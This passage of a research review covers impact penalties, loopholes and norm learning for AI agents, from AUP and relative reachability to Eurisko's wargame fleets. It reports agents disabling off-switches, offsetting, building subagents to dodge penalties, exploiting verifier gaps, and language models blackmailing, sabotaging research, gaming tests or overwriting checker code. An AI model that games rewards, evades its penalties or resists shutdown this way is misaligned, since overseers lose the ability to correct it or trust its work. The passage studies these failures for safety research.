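The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works if nothing else changes the world. But suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can undo the meal once the customer has eaten it, so an agent penalised relative to the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*.

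The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline has its own loophole. In another toy environment, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can remove the deviation by collecting its reward, then putting the vase back and letting it break, which is called *offsetting*.

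Suppose each step with the vase off the belt adds 1 to the penalty and there are 15 steps left. Leaving the vase in safety earns 50 − 15 = 35, while putting it back on the belt after one step earns about 49. The penalty is meant to prevent damage, but as written it covers differences from the baseline, so the agent causes damage to reduce it.

When Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in this environment, most penalties that used the inaction baseline led to offsetting. The main exceptions were penalties that covered only irreversible changes. The agent can undo the rescue, so those penalties don't apply to it.

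*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a fix called the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase. After that, standing still incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, no penalty with this baseline led to offsetting.

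The fix has costs:

- **Delayed effects.** If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, by which time the breakage is part of the baseline. The designer therefore has to simulate what would happen later with and without the action, which takes a model of the environment.
- **Dangerous defaults.** If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car pays no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.
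- **No reason to tidy up.** Some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens a door pays for the consequences at that moment, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door behind it.

### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose the measure d. One option is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. However, this measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

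*Relative reachability* measures how many options the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of possible states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can ever get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, it also falls as the agent needs more steps to reach x, so the penalty also applies to some reversible changes.

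For example, suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At the start, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75.

The measure penalises greater damage more heavily, but each additional bit of damage soon adds very little to the penalty. In a room with many vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − (½)^k, so the eleventh broken vase adds less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. This could help, but somebody would again have to convey which things matter.

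### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach states. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns Q-values for each of them. The penalty for action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

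where Q_i is the value for auxiliary reward i and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE is usually the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by going through a vase or around it. There are two auxiliary rewards, one for displaying the vase and one for recharging. The table uses λ = 0.67, the paper's default.

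| Move | Task reward | Q, display | Q, recharge | Penalty / scale | R_AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Through the vase | 1 | 0 | 9 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Around the vase | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 | **0.87** |

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the one the designer should have written. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one task five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one.

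AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that people have shut down, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains too can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only losses.

A general penalty can also produce inactivity if its weight λ is too high. In tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. All the auxiliary values then fell to 0, which made the penalty equal to the scale it is divided by and left a reward of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

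### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five small gridworlds. Each had a side effect that the task reward didn't cover: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. "Yes" in the table means that the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
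|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, no model of the environment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

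The full version succeeded in every test without being given a description of any side effect, but it had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead. The version without a model disabled the off-switch because its one-step comparison could not fully capture the delayed effect on its abilities. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline as AUP and also penalised gains.

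The exact form of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises the broader objection that impact measures require observable states, whereas advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe.

### The subagent loophole

Stuart Armstrong has used a thought experiment in a gridworld to analyse another loophole. An agent subject to an impact penalty might build a second agent, or *subagent*, whose acts the penalty doesn't count.

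A robot gets a discounted reward of 1 when it or a subagent reaches a blue button. The penalty is a simple form of AUP with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button 8 steps from the robot's starting point. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty applies if the robot moves closer than 8 steps to the red button, because it could then reach the button sooner than if it had stayed at its starting point. The short route to the blue button passes too close to the red one, but the robot can avoid the penalty by following a long corridor, which takes 28 steps.

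But the robot can also assemble a subagent from nearby parts and send it along the short route, which takes 9 steps. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot itself could reach the red button, and this doesn't change because the robot hasn't moved. If γ is 0.99 and the subagent takes 5 steps to build, delegating is worth 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87, compared with 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.75 for the corridor. However, the robot has to give up some control over the subagent, because if the subagent would obey an order to press the red button, giving that order would count as part of the robot's own ability.

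Delegation is even easier under the stepwise baseline. Once the subagent exists, the robot can stand still, and the penalty is 0 whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and Armstrong shows how the robot could avoid that penalty by programming the subagent not to affect the robot's own ability to reach the red button until construction is over. Simulating later steps constrains the subagent more but doesn't close the loophole in general.

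The fix for offsetting therefore makes delegation easier. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline is more resistant to delegation, because it compares the state of the world with a fixed alternative, regardless of who caused the change. Its undiscounted version also avoided offsetting in experiments by Krakovna and colleagues. But when it penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. It also does not penalise harm that the agent can reverse.

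The designer could try to fix this by counting the subagent's abilities as well, but would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot might use a rolling boulder, which has no choices to measure. If the penalty counted everyone's abilities, the robot would be penalised when people became more capable and might try to prevent this.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a theoretical paper about agents that accept correction, requires any agent they create to inherit their values. These include a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything, which ranks above the task reward. The inheritance rule covers subagents created by a recognised "spawn" action, but it's unclear how it would apply to a boulder. The ranking means that no task reward can outweigh an appreciable impact, which would be a problem for an agent making an omelette.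 Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these safety requirements, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Side effects in recent agents

Researchers continue to adapt these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) averages the losses across several value functions and uses the stepwise baseline. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace AUP's Q-values with scores from other AI models. As the agent acts, they raise the penalty's weight after a violation and lower it otherwise, to keep the violation rate near a chosen target.

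They tested this with a language model playing a text adventure game. Without a penalty, it committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5. A moderate penalty therefore reduced violations without lowering the reward in this game. However, someone must define a violation before the method can adjust the weight. The experiment used a list of 13 kinds of unethical conduct, so harms outside that list wouldn't raise the weight.

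Work on language-model agents has mostly examined side effects in evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as when a model forwarded one of two matching emails without asking which the user meant. On unambiguous tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

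This test gives each task a set of permitted changes and counts any other change as damage. It doesn't measure lost options. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach in training. They trained a tutoring model that manages students' files and records, and gave it zero reward for any attempt that included a prohibited change, however good its teaching was. For example, it had to explain probability without recording that the student had practised it.

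Side-effect failures fell from 84 to 18 in 180 trials, and fully successful trials rose from 92 to 145. The model learned to leave records alone more easily than to edit them selectively. Its successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 on explanation tasks, where it mainly had to avoid changing the student's profile, but stayed at 12 out of 30 on diagnostic tasks, which required some updates. Wang and colleagues tested only the full reward, which also scored teaching quality and the order of the work, so the zero-reward rule may not account for all the improvement. The rule also requires permitted changes to be specified separately for every task.

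A check meant to confirm that an agent changed nothing else can still miss side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined two sets of automated checks that researchers also use to compute training rewards. In one task, an agent had to ask three coworkers to pay for their share of a dinner. A run that sent one request twice still passed, because the check matched requests to coworkers without counting them. Adding a count fixed this. Abrich wrote the faulty runs by hand, so they show that the gaps exist but not how often agents exploit them.

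### Whether low impact is the right aim

Sometimes an agent should make a large change. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of urgent medical equipment, delivering the equipment quickly matters more than keeping the vase intact, but the impact penalty for breaking the vase is the same as on any other day. The designer could raise the reward for urgent deliveries, but would have to foresee the need.

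Defenders reply that the penalty is a safeguard, not a full account of what people value. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated process of observing and correcting mistakes. The penalty is meant to keep those mistakes correctable, and its weight reflects how wrong the designer suspects the reward is. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution either, and they describe avoiding the failures they tested as a bare minimum.

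This is a good reply when the main danger is that the agent will do something irreversible. It is weaker in an emergency, because waiting can cause irreversible harm too. If a patient dies because the robot did nothing, the death is part of the inaction baseline, so the robot is not penalised for it.

Norms also protect things that are easy to restore, such as sleep. Suppose an impact penalty subtracted c from the hospital robot's return for disturbing sleepers. The corridor and bedroom routes would each return 6 − c, and ringing the bell before using the corridor would return 5 − c. One penalty would therefore cover both loopholes, although the robot would still stay at its charging point if c were above 6. But undiscounted relative reachability would set c to 0 if the patients could go back to sleep. AUP could do better if the designer included an auxiliary reward for patients being asleep.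 The designer would then have to specify what the norm protects, but not every act that threatens it.

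## The view that agents must learn what norms are for

The hospital robot would learn what the corridor rule protects if it received an auxiliary reward when patients were asleep. Some researchers think every norm needs something like this. They argue that an agent should infer a norm's purpose, or defer to the judgement of the community the norm serves, and treat any written list of norms as a partial guide. Lawyers have long experience with this idea because taxpayers and companies also game written rules.

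### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides after people act what a standard required. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

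A norm penalty is a rule, since the designer defines ω in advance. The corresponding standard might be "don't disturb patients without good reason", and somebody would have to judge each night's deliveries against it. This would take a lot of time, because the learner needs many attempts. If a nurse spent one minute per episode, judging a million episodes would take about eight years of full-time work. The designer could have people judge only a sample, or train another model to judge, but that model might have loopholes of its own.

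Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as a rule requires if they can easily work out how it applies to their plans. That clarity also helps anyone who wants to get around the rule, because they can see exactly where it stops applying.

### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and society, interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about how businesses exploit this clarity. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws partly on joint research with Christopher Whelan into company accounts. McBarnet's term *creative compliance* means keeping to the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. People do this by looking for gaps, restructuring their affairs to fit an exemption, or staying just outside a rigid definition.

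For example, some British employers avoided national insurance, a charge on wages, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, so employers switched to fine wine. Wine isn't traded on such an exchange but is easy to turn into cash, so it was a close substitute for the shares.

Another device, the "orphan subsidiary", let companies hide debts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and a 1985 statute counted a company as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could set up a company, take half the shares and give its bank the other half. Each appointed half the directors, so the new company didn't count as a subsidiary. But the parent's directors had two votes for every one held by the bank's directors, so the parent still controlled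 the board's decisions.

McBarnet argues that flaws in the law don't by themselves lead people to satisfy its letter while defeating its purpose. People must also see the law as material to work on rather than as a legitimate policy to carry out. Training on R_task − λω gives a learner no reason to treat a penalty as anything other than material to work on.

### How the law looks past the letter

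Courts can read a law in light of its purpose, which lawyers call *purposive interpretation*. The majority in *Riggs v. Palmer* did this when it denied Elmer Palmer his grandfather's property. An article in the trade magazine Tax Adviser suggests that once British judges have established the facts and worked out what the words of a tax law mean, they see no practical difference between the law and its spirit.

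McBarnet describes broader powers that regulators and courts have used against creative compliance. UK accounting regulators adopted a general principle that companies must report the substance of their transactions. In the 1980s, UK courts began to look at substance rather than form in tax cases. A 1989 statute dealt with orphan subsidiaries by making the test whether the parent had an interest in a company and dominated it in practice. Australia has a General Anti-Avoidance Rule, which can override literal compliance with specific tax rules.

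A similar power could help the hospital. Suppose the corridor penalty and the bell exception stay as they were, but a nurse reviews a random 5% of nights. The nurse subtracts 200 if the robot disturbed someone without good reason, or failed to deliver medicine when it had an acceptable way to do so. The expected deduction for a night with either failure is 0.05 × 200 = 10.

| Option | Corridor penalty only | With the nurse's review |
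|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −34 | −44 |
| Through a bedroom | **6** | −4 |
| Ring bell, then corridor | 5 | −5 |
| Stay put | 0 | −10 |
| Round outside | −2 | **−2** |

The outside route now has the highest return, although nobody wrote a rule about bedrooms, bells or idleness. The corridor trip is still worth 6 when a patient really rings. However, the nurse has to be able to tell what happened. If the nurse recognises a bedroom trip as a disturbance with probability d, that route is worth 6 − 10d and is again the best option when d is below 0.8.

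### Learning norms from sanctions

The robot can learn from a deduction that it did something wrong, but not why it was wrong. Researchers at DeepMind have studied how much agents can learn about norms from punishment alone.

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) placed groups of eight agents in a simulated field of coloured berries. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act, after which further berries are worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to learn which berry poisoned it.

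In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that breaks a taboo is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Any agent can fire a beam that takes 35 points from its target. The shooter loses 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent but gains 15 for firing at a marked one. If we ignore the poison, a taboo berry is worth eating only if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%, so the taboo works only if agents are good at enforcing it.

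The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo on eating it, and they became better at punishing offenders before they began to avoid it. Köster and colleagues also added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry. A later summary of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), compares such rules to customs like men wearing trousers and not skirts.

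The silly rule reduced poisoning further, apparently because it gave the agents more practice at punishing. Among 15 populations with only the important taboo, those that punished more in early training spent much less time poisoned later (correlation of −0.79). But each punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20, and the silly rule raised total reward only in the middle of training.

Köster and colleagues then put single agents in an empty room with one berry. Agents trained under both taboos had learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. The two rules look the same to an agent that has not learned about the poison. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid a second poisonous berry of a different colour if nobody punished eating it.

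The experimenters chose the taboos in that study, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour. Each agent trains a *classifier* on a public record of punishments to predict what the group would punish. The agent earns a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for punishing when it doesn't.

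In one game, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more common it is, so everyone gains if the group agrees on a colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and none prefers blue. Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers settled on a single colour more often than groups without them and earned more in total. Groups with classifiers also earned more in 10 runs of a game about cleaning up pollution.

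But some groups settled on blue. If the agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't contribute, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group kept to a norm that none of its members would have chosen.

Another weakness of learning from sanctions is that a norm everyone obeys produces no new examples of punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's return rose early and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat behaviour that had died out.

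### Why punishments don't reveal a purpose

Suppose the hospital robot considers two explanations for its penalties. Under H₁, the hospital objects to robots in the corridor. Under H₂, it objects to noise near sleeping patients. Bayes' rule says how a record of penalties should change the odds between them:

P(H₂ | record) / P(H₁ | record) = [P(H₂) / P(H₁)] × [P(record | H₂) / P(record | H₁)]

If the robot has only ever driven down the corridor while patients slept, both explanations predict the same penalties, so the last factor is 1 and more such penalties would not change the odds. The explanations make different predictions about the bedroom, so what the robot does there depends on which one it found more plausible before it saw any penalties. The robot would learn more from a single unpenalised trip past an empty ward than from all the other trips.

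In the simulation by Vinitsky and colleagues, a transgression was by definition whatever the group had punished in similar situations, so there was nothing further to discover. But human norms usually have reasons, and people use what they know of those reasons to judge new cases. Stanczak and colleagues want language models to acquire *normative competence*, the ability to judge whether behaviour is appropriate in its context.

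Language models train on text in which people explain and argue about norms, so they may start with better guesses about the purposes of norms than agents in a berry field do. But that text can be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a proposal to train agents on children's stories and warns that stories even ten years old may reflect parenting norms that people have since abandoned.

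### Teaching a language model reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations improve the conduct of Anthropic's Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which the model could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples.

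| Further training | Size | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows both show a model behaving well in situations much like the test. The main difference is that the model discusses its ethical reasons in the third row, while in the second it might simply ignore the opportunity to misbehave.

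In the advice examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude helps the user think through the choice. Claude faces no temptation itself, so what it learned from giving advice had to carry over to its own actions. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

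Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative, because it lowered the misbehaviour rate without improving results on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice, by contrast, did best on a broader measure of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither dealt with blackmail specifically. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

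These results support teaching reasons, but the dilemmas tested whether a model would do something obviously wrong, not whether it would look for a loophole in a penalty. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim or believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training environments that encourage it.

### Models that endorse a principle without following it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, set up a case much like the robot's, where the behaviour has two possible explanations. A language model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run, and it could be following a seven-clause charter or simply maximising profit. The researchers first trained models on documents that described one of these motives, then gave them 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

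When the motives later conflicted, models given documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and models given documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The examples fit either motive, so the documents determined which one the models usually followed, as a prior would in Bayes' rule.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. A reward with a loophole could do similar damage, because it favours the wrong motive every time the agent finds the loophole. Models trained with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose profit.

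Principles also carried over weakly to rules that the worked examples left out. When the examples all favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its clauses, one model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never read about the charter. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't yet show that training on such documents can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they note that leading AI companies may use different methods from theirs.

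Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between a model's stated views and its behavior. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned in unrelated ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find faults. The model's answers came to express this view and defend it when challenged.

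Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat. The documents had made its misalignment worse, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. But when they instead told a model in its training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this case, it cheated without becoming more misaligned in general.

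### Changing the instructions and keeping the reward

That technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before the model goes into use. They hope the model learns to misbehave only when told to. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained this way on code that gamed its tests later wrote correct solutions more often and gamed tests less often than one trained without the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models exploited a loophole almost every time in training and almost never after the instruction was removed.

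*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a training method that leaves the scoring rule unchanged. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then replaces that prompt with one that permits misbehaviour and trains the model as if it had answered the second prompt.

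In a simplified form, ordinary reinforcement learning samples an answer y to a prompt x and adjusts the model in the direction

r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of that answer and r(y) is its reward. Recontextualization samples y from π(· | x₋), where x₋ is the discouraging prompt, but adjusts the model in the direction

r(y) ∇ log π(y | x₊)

where x₊ is the permissive prompt. Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot. Told never to disturb patients, it goes around the outside on most nights. The designer then trains it on those trips as if the instruction had been that any route would do. It practises good conduct even where the instructions would excuse bad conduct, and if it does cut through a bedroom, it learns to associate this with having permission.

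The method reduced four kinds of gaming: writing worse answers that fit the evaluation criteria, writing code that passes incorrect tests by treating them as special cases, overwriting the function that checks the code, and flattering users. It required no improvement to the reward, and the models could still give useful answers.

Neither method removes the loophole. The hospital reward is still higher for the bedroom route than for the outside route, so training still reinforces every bedroom trip the agent makes. The methods change when a model games a reward, but that doesn't teach it what a norm is for.

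The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication that found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and cites a finding that statements worded like an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite.

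### The case for clear rules

Defenders of clear rules can point out that a norm's purpose is often disputed. The hospital might have banned robots from the corridor to protect sleep, to limit infection or to keep the way clear for emergencies. A detour through bedrooms would defeat the first two purposes but not the third. According to Tax Adviser, judges have sometimes said they couldn't interpret a law by its purpose because they couldn't discern one, and in other cases parliament could not have foreseen the relevant commercial developments. Asking a community doesn't always help, since it may have settled on the equivalent of blue berries.

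A rule also limits the power of whoever applies it. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, argues that the language of rules can, and sometimes should, restrict a decision-maker's choices. Anyone who checks the robot's log will reach the same answer about whether it entered a marked cell, but people may disagree about whether it had a good reason to wake somebody.

Judgement is especially hard to verify in a language model. In Baines and colleagues' study, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time endorsed it about equally in conversation, so a developer who asked about their principles would have learned almost nothing about how they would act. Automated judges can be unreliable too. Kutasov and colleagues used a model of human preferences to select training examples, and this worked even less well than selecting answers that merely avoided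 the misconduct. They think the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas.

Principles may also fail against those most determined to get around them. McBarnet (2010) reports in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* that, after the 2008 banking crisis, officials at the UK's financial regulator concluded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". An agent that only maximises reward is an extreme case of such an individual.

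### Combining rules with judgement

McBarnet replies that critics have confused principles with lenient enforcement. The UK regulator had set broad standards and then trusted banks to meet them, but a regulator can also enforce a principle strictly. Detailed rules hadn't restrained the banks either. In 2003, one international bank studied new US accounting rules for ways to keep debts off its balance sheet. The bank's "holy grail" was a defensible measure of each party's interest that didn't closely match who bore the risk.

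US prosecutors tried a stricter form of judgement after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used such devices to hide its debts. They agreed not to prosecute several banks involved if committees of senior executives approved the banks' complex deals, considering their purpose and effects as well as whether they were legal. The agreements also prohibited any deal intended to make a company's accounts misleading, even if it broke no specific rule. The committees addressed part of the worry about discretion, because named people were responsible for each decision.

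AI developers can also combine fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone create biological weapons, and leaves most other things to Claude's judgement. Fixed rules suit severe, easily recognised harms, where a model shouldn't be open to persuasion. Norms like the hospital's need judgement because they require different conduct depending on who is asleep and who has called for help.

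The developer still has to check that judgement, and testing a model's conduct is more reliable than asking for its opinions. Baines and colleagues could tell their models apart because they tested them on cases where the charter and profit led to different choices. Similarly, a hospital could put the robot on a test ward with an unmarked bedroom and a bell within reach. This can catch a robot that has learned only the letter of the rule, but somebody has to think of a case where the letter and the purpose diverge.

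## Does adding a penalty for each loophole ever finish the job?

The hospital robot eventually ran out of loopholes, but by then it had also stopped delivering medicine. So patching *converges* in a useful sense only if the agent stops finding new loopholes and still does its task.

### What each view predicts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument from contracts implies that some gaps will remain however many patches are added. The nearest unblocked strategy argument goes further and predicts a new workaround after each patch. Researchers who write norms in deontic logic expect less work, since one well-drafted condition can close many related loopholes. Those who favour a general penalty for side effects hope it will make most patches unnecessary. If agents must learn what norms are for, patching ends only when they can generalise from the patches they have seen.

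A simple calculation separates a job that ends from one that doesn't. Suppose each patch closes one loophole and opens m new ones on average. Starting from a single loophole, the designer should expect to write

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

patches if m is below 1. That is 2 patches if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. The value of m depends on the agent as well as the rules, because a more capable agent may find a use for a patch's side effects that a weaker one would miss.

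### Eurisko and the changing wargame

Eurisko, the fleet-design program, won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The game, Trillion Credit Squadron, was based on the science-fiction game Traveller, and its rules filled more than 100 pages. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, choosing about 50 features for each ship, such as its armour, engines and guns.

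In *Nature of Heuristics III*, Lenat describes giving Eurisko 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions and looked for general rules that would favour the winning design. It used those rules to guide its next changes. The early changes were random, but patterns soon emerged, including the advantages of more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

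Eurisko used explicit rules of thumb called heuristics rather than a policy trained towards a higher expected return, so it was not a reinforcement learner. But each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it proved useful, and this number could be gamed. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a heuristic that did nothing useful but kept raising its worth by looking for the most valuable new concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

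Lenat also helped the program by reading its results each morning, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Opponents typically brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In the most common kind of battle, Eurisko lost about half its fleet and destroyed all of its opponent's.

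Several features of the fleet exploited the rules without making much naval sense. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left them with enough. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary enemies could never hit. If the battle went badly, every other ship could withdraw for repairs while this one held the line, and the battle would in effect start again.

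*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) is a draft of the patches the organisers had in mind. It would abolish repairs and give every ship some chance of being hit. Human players were evidently looking for loopholes too. Designers had been buying single batteries of many weapons to exploit a damage rule, so the draft would have one hit destroy a small battery outright. Many players were also trying to use robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots, so the draft would tighten the ban on them.

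In a comment included in the draft, a reviewer warns that a new rule about large guns could cause disputes because of how it interacts with the method for resolving combat. A patch like that can raise m even if it fixes the problem that prompted it.

Eurisko's 1982 fleet was nearly the opposite of its first. Most of the ships were very fast and had no armour. The new rules had made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but the more general heuristics still worked. One was to choose a design that was nearly, but not quite, extreme. What Eurisko had learned from the old rules also made its next search faster. According to Johnson, the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the event, which Lenat said would not have been enough time in the first year.

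Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to compete again and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. If so, they finally resorted to excluding the optimiser instead of writing another patch.

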